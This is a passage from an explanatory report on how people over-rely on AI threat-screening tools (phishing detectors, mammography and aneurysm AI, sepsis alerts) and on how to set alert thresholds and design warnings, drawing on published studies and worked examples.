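Some medical studies also found that experienced people are less likely to be misled when an AI raises a false alarm than when it fails to flag a problem. In Taib and colleagues' study, readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy breasts that the AI wrongly marked, compared with 21% when they worked alone. This may be because the AI showed every mark that scored at least 10 out of 100, so a wrong mark could have a reassuringly low score. In an example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the marks on a healthy mammogram scored 35, 35 and 10, and the number of readers who suspected cancer fell from six to two.

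Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, also found that radiologists flagged fewer cases with AI. The radiologists judged 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and then with it. With AI, they changed 168 readings from "suspicious" to "clear" and six from "clear" to "suspicious". Of the 168 changes, 111 were correct and 57 dismissed a cancer. After the radiologists had discussed the flagged cases, their hit rate fell from 81% without AI to 75% with it, and their false alarm rate fell from 33% to 14%.

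In other experiments, wrong advice strongly affected experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how likely cancer is. The radiologists believed that an AI had suggested a rating for each mammogram. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

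| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after correct advice | Correct ratings after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The aneurysm study by Kim and colleagues looks more reassuring. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, once with a commercial AI tool and once without it, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless spot as an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel that can burst. The three inexperienced radiologists rated these spots as certainly harmless 63% of the time without AI, but only 23% of the time with it. They also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans with AI, compared with nine without it. The three very experienced radiologists gave the "certainly harmless" rating 63% of the time in both conditions.

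The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong advice with correct advice, and no one in their experiment worked without advice. If correct advice helped the very experienced radiologists, their unaided score would have been below 82.3%, and wrong advice lowered it by less than the full 37-point gap. Kim and colleagues compared the same radiologists with and without AI, which is a better test, but they had only three people per group.

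The aneurysm study tested only false alerts, while the mammography experiment also included ratings that were too low. According to Romeo and Conti, experience reduced errors of commission in that experiment, but errors of omission were similar at every level of experience. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a rating that was too high.

Confidence may partly explain overreliance. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that the study's inexperienced radiologists rated the AI's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2.

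Overreliance also seems to depend on how easily people can check the advice. A very experienced radiologist can look at a spot the tool has marked and recognise it as a harmless loop in a blood vessel. A BI-RADS suggestion gives the radiologist no obvious place to look, and there is even less to check when the tool flags nothing.

A small simulation supports this explanation. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of breast images, with a correct or incorrect AI estimate of the cancer risk. When the AI's estimate for a cancer was wrongly low, early-stage residents chose the right management 48% of the time, compared with 92% when the estimate was correct. Advanced residents were not misled, and scored 96% and 88% respectively. The descriptions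 listed the relevant findings, so the residents did not have to search an image for something the AI had missed. The wrong estimates were also off by at least 33 percentage points, which an advanced resident could easily notice.

The next table puts the results on one scale. Each cell gives the error rate without wrong advice, then with it.

| Study | People | Wrong alert | Wrong all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|
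| Bono | Security analysts | 48% → 54% | 17% → 46% |
| Taib and colleagues | Experienced breast screening readers | 79% → 61% | 29% → 61% |
| Kim and colleagues | Inexperienced radiologists | 37% → 77% | Not tested |
| Kim and colleagues | Very experienced radiologists | 37% → 37% | Not tested |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Early-stage residents | 24% → 52% | 8% → 52% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Advanced residents | 4% → 8% | 12% → 4% |

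In the aneurysm study, an "error" is any suspicion about a harmless spot. The residents' first figure comes from cases where the AI's advice was correct, because no resident worked without AI.

In the medical studies in the table, the AI was wrong in about half of the cases, far more often than in everyday use. People who see errors that often may become wary, so overreliance could be worse with a tool that is nearly always right. Bono's trial was more realistic, with two wrong verdicts in 25 emails, and he reports that this accuracy was close to Microsoft's measurements of the assistant. But a tool's real misses are probably harder to spot than his planted ones, which controls caught 83% of the time. If so, trusting the tool when it flags nothing does less harm in everyday use than in the trial, because people would miss more of those threats anyway.

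### Judging before seeing the advice

If anchoring causes overreliance, people should do better when they commit to an answer before seeing the tool's. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think, including making them wait for the advice. As a group, these methods reduced overreliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants liked them less because they took more effort.

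In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed arm and hand X-rays to 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, who gave an answer before and after the AI's feedback. Students said they had changed their minds after 33% of the AI's diagnoses, and qualified staff after 19%. Accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points among students and 4.3 among qualified staff when the AI was wrong, and rose by 13.0 and 14.7 points respectively when it was right.

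These losses are much smaller than the gaps in the mammography experiment, perhaps partly because participants made their own judgments first. But the AI was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations, and participants' trust in it fell during the study, so they had other reasons to resist it.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer can also make people too stubborn. Cabitza and colleagues (2023), whose study Romeo and Conti review, found that some clinicians who judged first kept their own answer when the AI disagreed, and that others became complacent about later cases when it agreed. Showing the AI's answer first improved overall accuracy but misled people more when that answer was wrong.

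Pesapane says in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that judging a case before seeing the AI's output is the easiest protection against anchoring. This adds little work for a radiologist who has to read every scan anyway, but much more for a security team that bought a tool to avoid reading every email. In the aneurysm study, radiologists looked at the AI's marks first and took 136 seconds per scan instead of 179, a saving that judging first could eliminate. A security team could instead ask analysts to judge a random tenth of emails before seeing the tool's verdict. That would limit anchoring only on those emails, but it would also let the team measure overreliance.

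### Training people on the tool's errors

General training about AI seems to be weak protection against overreliance. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues (2026), which Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases using a language model. Half of the physicians received advice with serious errors in three of the cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the other half. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm. A little knowledge of AI might even increase overreliance, since Horowitz and Kahn (2024) found the most overreliance among people with a moderate understanding of AI.

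Telling people the tool's overall accuracy isn't enough either. Bono's analysts knew that about one in 20 clearances was wrong, and still missed nearly half of the threats the tool had wrongly cleared. But in the experiment on selecting job candidates, participants checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly after the researchers warned them about possible errors, and more thorough checking led to more accurate decisions.

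Letting people experience the errors may work better, but the order matters. Nourani and colleagues (2022) found that people who saw a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors from overreliance than those who saw its strengths first, but they also underestimated what the system could do. The mammography and aneurysm studies did the reverse, starting with trust-building examples in which the AI was always right.

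For a phishing tool, the most useful training would probably cover the types of attack the tool tends to miss, such as a fake invoice with no link. Analysts could then check invoices more carefully, whereas analysts taught only that the tool has a 5% error rate wouldn't know which cleared emails to check. Nobody seems to have compared these two kinds of training in threat screening.

### Planting test cases

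Just as airports plant artificial threats in X-ray images, a security team could plant simulated phishing emails falsely marked "not malicious", then tell analysts which ones they missed. Analysts rarely get this feedback when they miss real threats.

Bono's trial shows that planted errors can measure overreliance, but not that they reduce it, because each analyst saw only one of each kind and the trial didn't test whether analysts became more careful. Measurement also takes many cases. If the true miss rate is about 30%, it takes about 80 planted emails to estimate it to within 10 percentage points. A team of eight could reach that total with 10 emails each, but a score based on 10 emails would be too imprecise to judge an individual analyst.

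Planting too many threats could make analysts overly suspicious. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, half of the mammograms showed cancer, and radiologists working without AI caught 81% of the cancers and raised false alarms on 33% of the healthy women. The radiologists who had first read the same mammograms in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, caught 61% of the cancers and raised false alarms on 2% of the healthy women. The researchers think the radiologists in the study gradually noticed how common cancer was and became more willing to report it.

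### Leaving cleared cases unreviewed

If analysts usually accept the tool's clearances, an employer can stop asking them to review cleared cases. Microsoft's assistant works this way by default, closing the reports it classifies as harmless. Bono argues that this reduces protection only slightly, because analysts would mostly have agreed with the assistant.

Reviewing only the emails that an AI assistant flags saves time. Bono estimates that analysts who did this would find 6.5 times as many threats per minute as controls who reviewed every email. That estimate assumes that the assistant makes no mistakes, as on the original 93 emails. If 20% of emails are malicious and the assistant catches 80% of them, with 80% of its alerts correct, the estimate falls to 3.1 times. In both scenarios, 83% of the gain comes from skipping emails the assistant cleared and 17% from its verdicts and explanations.

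If analysts skip the emails the assistant clears, its misses become final. If it flags 80% of threats and analysts confirm 88% of those, together they catch 70%. Controls caught 79%. Bono reports no significant difference after adjusting for experience, but the trial was too small to rule out a meaningful loss. If analysts also reviewed the cleared emails and caught 54% of the threats among them, the total would rise to 81%. Human review is therefore still useful even when overreliance weakens it.

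The extra review is less worthwhile when the tool misses fewer threats. In the trial, reviewing the 20 cleared emails took about 37 minutes and caught 0.54 threats on average, which works out to a little over an hour per threat caught. With the sensitive setting from the earlier example, one cleared email in 87 would be phishing if 10% of reported emails were phishing. At the same speed and catch rate, analysts would then spend nearly five hours per threat caught. A bank might consider that worthwhile for emails to staff who can authorise payments, but not for every report.

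Wrongly closing a case can leave a threat undetected and also increase the risk it poses. The employee who reported the email was already suspicious, but a message calling it harmless could persuade them to open it.

An employer can also reduce human review without removing it. In MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial, AI helped sort mammograms by risk, and about 90% went to one radiologist with AI support instead of the usual two, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Sánchez reports that this cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds, many of which a radiologist could have missed earlier, were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women) than with the usual two radiologists (1.76 per 1,000).

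## Setting the alert threshold for real users and limited staff

The cost formula assumes that someone acts on every alert. When users ignore some alerts or staff run out of time, a threshold that scores better under the formula can stop fewer threats.

### When users heed only some warnings

In the example of 10,000 messages, the sensitive setting flags 90 of the 100 scams and the strict setting flags 70. Suppose users avoid 60% of the flagged scams under the sensitive setting, where most warnings are false, and 85% under the strict one. Suppose they also recognise and avoid 30% of the unflagged scams under both settings. These percentages are invented, but the experiments on false alarms would predict that users avoid a larger share of flagged scams under the strict setting.

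| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged scams that users avoid | 54 of 90 | 59.5 of 70 |
| Unflagged scams that users avoid | 3 of 10 | 9 of 30 |
| Scams stopped | 57 | 68.5 |
| False alarms | 495 | 99 |

The strict setting now stops more scams and raises fewer false alarms, so it is better however missed scams are weighed against false alarms. The sensitive setting would stop more scams only if users heeded more than about 73% of its warnings about real scams. This figure doesn't depend on how common scams are, since doubling the number of scams would double every number in the first three rows.

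Even if users heed more than 73% of the sensitive setting's warnings, each extra scam stopped comes with many false alarms. If they heeded 80%, the sensitive setting would stop 6.5 more scams than the strict setting, with 61 extra false alarms for each. That compares with about 20 extra false alarms for each extra scam flagged. Even if users heeded 85% of warnings under both settings, there would be 36 extra false alarms for each extra scam stopped. Users would avoid 17 of the 20 extra scams flagged, but they would have avoided six of those anyway, leaving 11 extra scams stopped.

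Compliance could plausibly fall from 85% to below 73%. Moving from the strict threshold to the sensitive one lowers the share of alerts that are real from 41% to 15%. In Schuler's meta-analysis, compliance falls by about 7 points for every 10-point drop in that share, which would take it from 85% to about 67% here. This estimate is rough, because the meta-analysis covers laboratory tasks and people may also heed a warning after checking it.

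Weather forecasters face the same problem. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) models a forecaster who issues a warning whenever the probability of severe weather exceeds a threshold. If users heeded every warning, the best threshold would be the cost of precautions divided by the loss they prevent, for example 1%. The model instead assumes that users heed a larger share of warnings when the threshold is higher. In one version, they heed 40% of warnings at a threshold of 1% and 79% at 30%. The best threshold is then about 30%, which cuts the total cost by more than half.

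That version assumes the forecaster is confident about half the time. When confident forecasts are rare and users are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saves less than 5%, because those users heed little except near-certain warnings and the forecaster can issue few of them. A stricter threshold therefore helps most when the tool can still flag many threats, as it does at the strict setting in the message example.

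### When staff can't check every alert

A security team can miss an attack that its software detected. *CORTEX* (2025) cites the breach at the retailer Target as a case in which a vendor's tool issued alerts but staff were overwhelmed by noise.

Suppose employees report 10,000 emails, of which 1,000 are phishing. The sensitive setting flags 1,350 of them, including 900 phishing emails, and the strict setting flags 790, including 700. If analysts have time for 600 alerts and take them in order of arrival, they will find about 400 phishing emails under the sensitive setting and 532 under the strict one. They will find more phishing emails under the sensitive setting only if they can check more than 1,050 alerts, which takes about 88 hours at five minutes each.

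*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses a more general version of this problem. In its model, an alert makes people more likely to ask for a service, but some people ask without an alert. The service has a fixed number of places, and if more people ask than there are places, who gets one is random. Similarly, some customers call a bank's fraud helpline because of a warning and others because they were already worried.

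Chan and colleagues look for the threshold that gives the most places in a service to people who need them. Some places stay empty if the tool flags too few people, but if it flags too many, people who don't need the service take places from people who do.

Their example has 100 people, whose probabilities of needing the service are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The tool ranks them perfectly. Each person has a 60% chance of asking for the service if flagged and a 10% chance if not. The table extends their example to more thresholds, and its last three columns give the expected number of people who need the service and get it.

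| Share flagged | People who ask | With 10 places | With 20 places | With 40 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Top 10% | 15 | 6.5 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Top 20% | 20 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Top 30% | 25 | 7.1 | 14.2 | 17.8 |
| Top 40% | 30 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 21.0 |
| Top 60% | 40 | 6.5 | 13.0 | 26.0 |
| Everyone | 60 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

With 20 places, flagging the top 20% fills every place. If the top 30% are flagged, five people who ask miss out, but slightly more places go to people who need the service, because flagged people make up 72% of those who ask instead of 60%. Flagging still more people reduces that number, because the newly flagged are less likely to need the service than the average person who already gets a place.

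The best policy is to flag whichever of these groups is larger:

- the group that is just large enough to fill the places
- the group that makes the average person served most likely to need the service, which in this example is the top 29%

Filling 40 places requires flagging the top 60%. With only 10 places, the people who ask without an alert would fill them all, so a manager who only matched alerts to capacity would flag nobody. Five people who need the service would then get it, instead of 7.1.

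The exact threshold matters little when places are scarce. With 20 places, flagging anywhere from 20% to 40% of people comes within 2% of the best result. But with 40 places, flagging 30% instead of 60% loses about a third of the benefit.

### A simulation of sepsis alerts

Half of the people in the example need the service, while threats are usually rare. Chan and colleagues also ran a more realistic simulation with records from eight hospitals in the NewYork-Presbyterian system. In the simulation, a physician assistant covered 200 patients per eight-hour shift and could check between 10 and 100 of them. The aim was to start treating patients who were developing sepsis before the shift ended.

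Two fixed thresholds, which flagged the top 20% or the top 40% of patients, lost up to 40% of the benefit of the best threshold. Making up that loss by adding staff would take about 67% more capacity. When the assistant could check only a few patients, the best threshold flagged about the top 8% with a commercial model from Epic, a health records company, and the top 5% with a model the researchers trained.

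The simulation also shows why a model that is more accurate overall isn't always the better choice. Epic's model had an AUC of 0.826 and the researchers' model had 0.806. But when the assistant could check 10 to 30 patients, the researchers' model led to timely treatment for 13.1% more sepsis cases on average, and up to 22.8% more. AUC gives equal weight to every threshold, including ones that would flag far more patients than anyone could check. The researchers' model was better than Epic's at the thresholds a busy assistant would use. A third model, with an AUC of 0.854, did no better than the researchers' model.

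The 22.8% gain amounts to less than one patient per shift. Only about 0.7% of the observations in the records came within eight hours before sepsis, so a shift of 200 patients would include one or two cases. The probabilities of checking a patient (60% after an alert and 10% without one) came from consultation with a clinician, not from measurements.

The model also leaves out the cry-wolf effect, because it keeps compliance at 60% however many false alarms the tool raises. Under the model, a service with enough capacity for everyone who might ask should flag everyone. This would make a scam warning useless, since users would soon ignore it. A team that expects compliance to fall should flag fewer cases than the model recommends, especially when it has plenty of staff.

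Security research on this problem also relies heavily on simulation. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* lists two earlier studies of how to select or route alerts when analysts are scarce. One simplified how analysts behave, and the other assumed that threats never change.

### If staff check the highest scores first

Chan and colleagues assume random allocation because many services work first-come, first-served or can't rank people for reasons of fairness. Security analysts can often sort alerts by score instead. With time for 600 alerts, they would then check the same 600 emails under either setting. With time for 1,000, they would find about 775 phishing emails under the sensitive setting and 700 under the strict one. A low threshold does no harm in this case, as long as analysts follow the ranking and the extra alerts don't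 make them careless.

When Chan and colleagues let staff give some or all places to the people with the highest scores, the best threshold fell. When all places went by score, flagging everyone could be best. Their original rule still came close to the best result in most simulations. The main exception was when staff could check very few patients, and a lower threshold did better there. In the sepsis simulation, the fixed thresholds lost up to 50% of the attainable benefit even when staff ranked patients.

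### Sending only the middle scores to a person

A tool can also have two thresholds. It clears cases below the lower one, escalates cases above the upper one and sends the rest to a person. If escalation means blocking an email automatically, the tool is advisory for only the middle group.

In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) choose the two thresholds to get the best results from a fixed number of human reviews. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad and the aim is to make the fewest errors, people should review the cases with scores closest to 50%, where the software is most likely to be wrong.

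For threats, the errors are rarely equally bad. A flawless review of a case with probability *p* of being a threat saves the cost of the software's best guess, which is the smaller of *p* × *C*_FN and (1 − *p*) × *C*_FP. If a review costs *k*, it is worthwhile when

*k*/*C*_FN < *p* < 1 − *k*/*C*_FP

Suppose a missed phishing email costs an employer $1,000 on average, blocking a legitimate email costs $20 and a review costs $5. The tool should clear emails with scores below 0.5%, block those above 75% and send the rest to analysts. Reviews are most valuable at a score of about 2%, which is also the best single threshold between clearing and blocking.

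Letting the tool clear emails with very low scores only works if those scores are accurate. If 6,000 emails score below 0.5% and the scores are well calibrated, at most 30 of them should be phishing. If the true rate is 2%, the tool clears 120 phishing emails. Analysts can test the scores by checking a random sample of cleared emails. Finding no phishing in 600 of them would give 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.5%.

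Muric and Minton found diminishing returns from human review in their simulations. They also applied the method to software that matches records about the same person or company. With people reviewing fewer than 3% of cases, they estimated an F1 score of over 0.985. This score combines the hit rate with the share of alerts that are real. But they had no correct answers to check the estimate against, so it depends on assuming that scores are calibrated and reviewers never make mistakes.

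Reviewing more alerts can reduce detection if reviewers make mistakes. In a simulation of security alerts, *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) found that the final detection rate fell as analysts' review capacity rose. The rate fell because the simulation counted every unreviewed alert as a detection that someone had acted on, so review could only remove detections. In a real security centre, unread alerts may lead to no action.

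### Evidence from breast screening

The largest field study of a two-threshold design, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites in Germany. The researchers had set the thresholds on older mammograms so that the software would tag about 60% as normal and about 1.5% as highly suspicious. Radiologists still read every mammogram, and the software alerted them to a highly suspicious one only if they had first judged it clear, which limits anchoring.

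Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. The alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. However, radiologists chose when to use the software, and some used it mainly for mammograms it had tagged as normal. The comparison therefore depends on a statistical correction for those choices.

Among the 262,055 mammograms tagged as normal, radiologists found 45 cancers, or about one per 5,800. They found one cancer per 7,700 mammograms when at least one of the two readers used the software, and one per 4,300 when neither did. Overreliance on the "normal" tag could explain this gap, but so could chance or the radiologists' choices about when to use the software.

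Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if the software had cleared these mammograms without a radiologist, reading work would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%. The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. The calculation could not include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, which may take two or three years to appear.

In a Spanish trial published in 2026, AI cleared low-risk mammograms without a radiologist. According to a summary by France's Institut national du cancer, the workload fell by 63.6% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But recalls rose by 14.8%, and the trial couldn't show that the recall rate was no worse than with standard reading. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the share of recalled women who had cancer stayed about the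 same.

The German calculation and the Spanish trial gave opposite results on recalls. A systematic review, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, found that designs of this type reduced recalls by 11% on average and the first round of reading by 44% to 70%. Differences in the number of cancers detected largely reflected how each study had set its thresholds. An organisation that adopts such a design therefore can't assume it will get the same results as another.

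Using two thresholds is riskier in screening for scams and phishing than for cancer, because attackers can keep rewording a message until it gets through and then send thousands of copies that no analyst will see.

The share of cleared cases that are harmless can hide this problem because it stays high when attacks are rare. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) also measures the share of attacks that the system wrongly dismisses and the share of alerts that it sends to an analyst. A low rate of needless escalation can be misleading too. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations*, tested three methods on 74,909 real alerts, and the best had a benign-escalation fraction of 0.000. A method that escalated almost nothing could match that, so the fraction is useful only alongside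 the hit rate, preferably for each type of attack.

### A procedure for choosing the threshold

1. **Run the tool on past cases.** Count the hits and false alarms at several thresholds, using cases with a realistic base rate. Before one hospital introduced a tool to speed up breast cancer diagnosis, researchers ran it on more than 114,000 archived mammograms to check that it wouldn't overwhelm diagnostic capacity, according to ICT&health's *AI triage tool reduces waiting times for breast cancer diagnosis*.
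2. **Estimate how people respond.** For each threshold under consideration, find the share of flagged threats that users avoid and the share of unflagged threats that they avoid anyway. Simulated scams or phishing emails can provide both numbers.
3. **Measure staff capacity.** Count how many alerts staff check in a busy week, how many cases reach them without an alert, and whether they start with the highest scores. Skip this step if users handle every warning themselves.
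4. **Calculate the results.** Work out how many threats each threshold would stop and how many false alarms it would raise. Discard any threshold that does worse than another on both.
5. **Apply the cost ratio.** Use it to choose among the remaining thresholds. A range, such as 20 to 50 false alarms per miss, is often enough.

Small errors in some of these inputs matter little. Chan and colleagues simulated a manager who estimated people's response rates from only 100 past cases, and the resulting threshold still achieved about 99% of the attainable benefit. But the simulation assumed that response rates don't change with the threshold.

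For warnings that go straight to users, the most important uncertainty is how compliance would change at an untried threshold. Roulston and Smith also considered this relationship poorly understood, and noted that it may depend on recent false alarms, in which case the best threshold would change over time. In the message example, the sensitive setting is 6.5 scams ahead of the strict one if compliance is 80%, but 11.5 behind if it is 60%. We can't tell which figure is right from records collected under the strict setting.

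The developer can measure how each setting affects compliance by randomly assigning users to one of the two. Measuring compliance to within 5 percentage points takes about 370 flagged scams, or roughly 41,000 messages at the sensitive setting. The trial should last long enough for users to experience the false alarms, since compliance in the first week may be much higher than after several months.

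## Deciding what the warning tells the user

The threshold determines which cases trigger an alert, but the developer also has to decide what the alert says. A phone could show the same "likely scam" warning on every flagged message. It could also show how likely the message is to be a scam, give a reason or highlight the suspicious part.

### Plain or graded alerts

A binary alarm has one threshold and one kind of alert. A likelihood alarm has several thresholds and a different alert for each range of scores, such as red for a probable threat and yellow for a possible one.

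In the example of 10,000 messages, a likelihood alarm could use both settings at once. Messages above the strict threshold would get a red warning, and messages between the two thresholds would get a yellow one. Of the 169 red warnings, 70 (41%) would be on real scams, compared with 20 (5%) of the 416 yellow ones. A binary alarm at the sensitive setting would flag the same 585 messages without showing the user which were more likely to be scams.

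*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared three alarms in a simulated chemical plant. Forty-four students ordered chemicals while an alarm checked 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. The students could repair a container but couldn't inspect it. Each alarm raised 68 alerts, and the students knew what share of the alerts in each colour were real.

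| Alarm | Colour | Alerts | Share that were real | Alerts students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three-stage | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Three-stage | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four-stage | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Four-stage | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| Four-stage | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

These responses imply about 22 unnecessary repairs with the binary alarm, 11 with three stages (counting green) and 9 with four. The implied number of flagged faults that students left unrepaired falls less, from 13 to 12 to 9, and Wiczorek and colleagues found no significant difference in misses. Using more than four stages may not help. *The more the better* found that people made more correct decisions with four or five stages than with three, but found no significant difference between four and five.

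The students almost completely ignored the yellow alerts in the four-stage system. This was sensible, because a miss and an unnecessary repair lost them the same number of points, so an alert with an 18% chance of being real wasn't worth acting on. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the same alert is worth acting on, and ignoring yellow alerts would mean missing about 6 of the 29 faults that the alarm had flagged. Users who get a yellow scam warning should therefore be asked to do something easy, such as checking the sender's number before replying.

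Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that students had mentally reduced the four stages to two. If so, a binary alarm with a stricter threshold might work just as well. The same laboratory later tested such an alarm. Its users missed fewer faults than users of either graded alarm, even though the alarm itself missed more, because they acted on its alerts consistently. Graded alerts can improve on an oversensitive binary alarm, but they may be no better than a binary alarm with a well-chosen threshold.

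Graded alerts can also save time when people can check them. In the same simulated plant, people who could look up the underlying data checked 92% of binary alarms, but only 37% of the red alarms in a three-stage system. The two groups made about the same number of mistakes, but the three-stage group got more of its other work done.

### Stating how accurate the tool is

*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) tested which accuracy figures are most useful to users. Sixty students did a tracking task that simulated controlling drones, and also had to spot people in the drones' photos with the help of a threat detector. They could see only one task at a time, so checking the photos made their tracking worse. Each student used a less accurate and a more accurate detector, and saw one of three kinds of accuracy figures for both.

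| Figures the students received | Less accurate detector | More accurate detector | Silences students relied on without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall share of correct verdicts | 74% | 90% | 47%, then 80% |
| Predictive values of an alert and of silence | 54% and 92% | 78% and 97% | 84%, then 91% |
| Hit rate and share of harmless cases left unflagged | 87% and 69% | 93% and 89% | 38%, then 60% |

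In the last column, the first figure is for the less accurate detector.

Students who knew the predictive values relied most on the absence of a warning, and they did better at tracking than students who knew the hit rate. Trust, compliance and accuracy at finding threats did not differ significantly between groups. Knowing the predictive values therefore helped by reducing unnecessary checking.

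Du and colleagues argue that predictive values are easier to act on than hit rates, because a hit rate is useful only when combined with the base rate, and people find that calculation difficult. A phone user who reads "detects 90% of scams" might think a warning is 90% likely to be right, but in the message example the likelihood is 15%. "About 15 of every 100 warnings are real scams" would be clearer, although a developer would have to recalculate the figure wherever scams are more or less common.

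Every group in the experiment was given accuracy figures, so it can't show whether disclosing them is better than saying nothing. Du and colleagues also treat a reliance rate close to the predictive value of silence as ideal, but how often people should check depends on how much harm a miss would do. Telling users that "99.9% of unflagged messages are safe" could make them careless, even though 99% of messages would be safe without the tool. "This tool misses about one scam in ten" is probably a better caution.

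Telling people the software's hit rate made their performance worse in an experiment by Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), reported in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*. They recruited 645 people, who did not need medical training, to look for cancer in 200 mammograms, 12 of which showed a cancer. Six of the seven groups had software that drew red boxes around suspicious areas. Depending on the group, it correctly marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers, and half of these six groups were told the figure. The informed groups raised more false alarms than the uninformed ones at 33% and 67%, but there was no difference at 83%. Knowing the hit rate did not affect misses at any of the three levels.

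Kunar and colleagues suggest that the informed groups may have trusted the software too much. But overtrust should have been greatest at 83%, where disclosure had no effect. The informed groups also showed no statistically significant increase in false alarms compared with people without software, while the uninformed group with the worst software raised fewer. Perhaps people who learned that the software was poor ignored it. Kunar and colleagues consider this possibility too, but they didn't ask participants what they thought of the software.

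The disclosed figure was also easy to misread. In every condition, the software put boxes on 47 of the 188 healthy mammograms. Only 10 of the 58 boxes (17%) marked a cancer in the 83% version, and 4 of 55 (7%) did in the 33% version. The experiment is good evidence against giving people a hit rate alone, but it doesn't show how they would have responded if told what share of the boxes marked a cancer.

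### Giving a reason or marking a location

Accuracy figures describe a tool's overall performance, whereas a reason can help the user judge a particular case. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check AI-generated answers to questions about three conservation articles, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the last saw an explanation by a language model that the researchers had instructed to justify the answer.

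| Supporting information | Answers people accepted | Wrong answers they caught | Correct answers they rejected | Seconds per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 72% | 74% | 9% | 46 |
| Relevant paragraphs | 65% | 81% | 16% | 33 |
| AI explanation | 87% | 40% | 2% | 25 |

The third and fourth columns are estimates calculated from the average acceptance and accuracy rates.

People given the paragraphs worked faster and still caught most of the errors, but they rejected more correct answers. People given the explanations worked even faster but missed most of the errors. Overall accuracy was between 81% and 86% in all three groups and did not differ significantly, because most answers were correct. Measuring only overall accuracy would not have revealed how many errors people missed with the explanations.

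Supporting information seems to help people catch errors when it gives them evidence to judge for themselves, and to make things worse when it only supports the tool's answer. In Bono's phishing trial, the wrong verdicts that misled analysts came with explanations supporting those verdicts. Kunar and colleagues' participants received a figure about the software, but nothing to help them check a particular box. The tasks were very different, so this comparison is only suggestive. Irons and colleagues also cite work in which explanations that gave arguments both for and against a claim showed promise for reducing overreliance, but did not eliminate it.

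A scam warning could therefore quote the request for gift cards and tell the user how to find the bank's official number. These details would give the user something to check, which a fluent explanation of why the message is fraudulent might not.

A correct warning can also give the wrong reason. In the test by Xu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 intervened in 231 of 240 rental scams, but its first intervention identified the wrong problem in 36 of them. In 35 of those 36 cases, the real problem was that the contact did not control the property. A renter warned about the contact's identity might confirm that the person is real, then pay a deposit for a flat that the person has no right to let.

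A highlight is quick to check, but it can be in the wrong place, like the misplaced alerts at the airport checkpoint, so developers should test whether reasons and highlights are correct.

### Saying "no threat found"

When no warning appears, users cannot tell whether the tool found nothing suspicious, failed to examine the message or was turned off. A "no threat found" label removes this ambiguity, but users may read it as a guarantee that the message is safe. In the message example, the sensitive setting would put that label on 9,415 messages, including 10 scams.

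Bono's trial didn't compare an explicit "not malicious" verdict with showing no verdict, so it can't show how much the wording contributed to the threats that analysts missed. On a phone, a small sign that scanning is on would resolve most of the ambiguity when no warning appears, without marking individual messages as safe. An analyst may need more detail, such as "no suspicious links found; attachment not checked".

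### Showing when the tool is unsure

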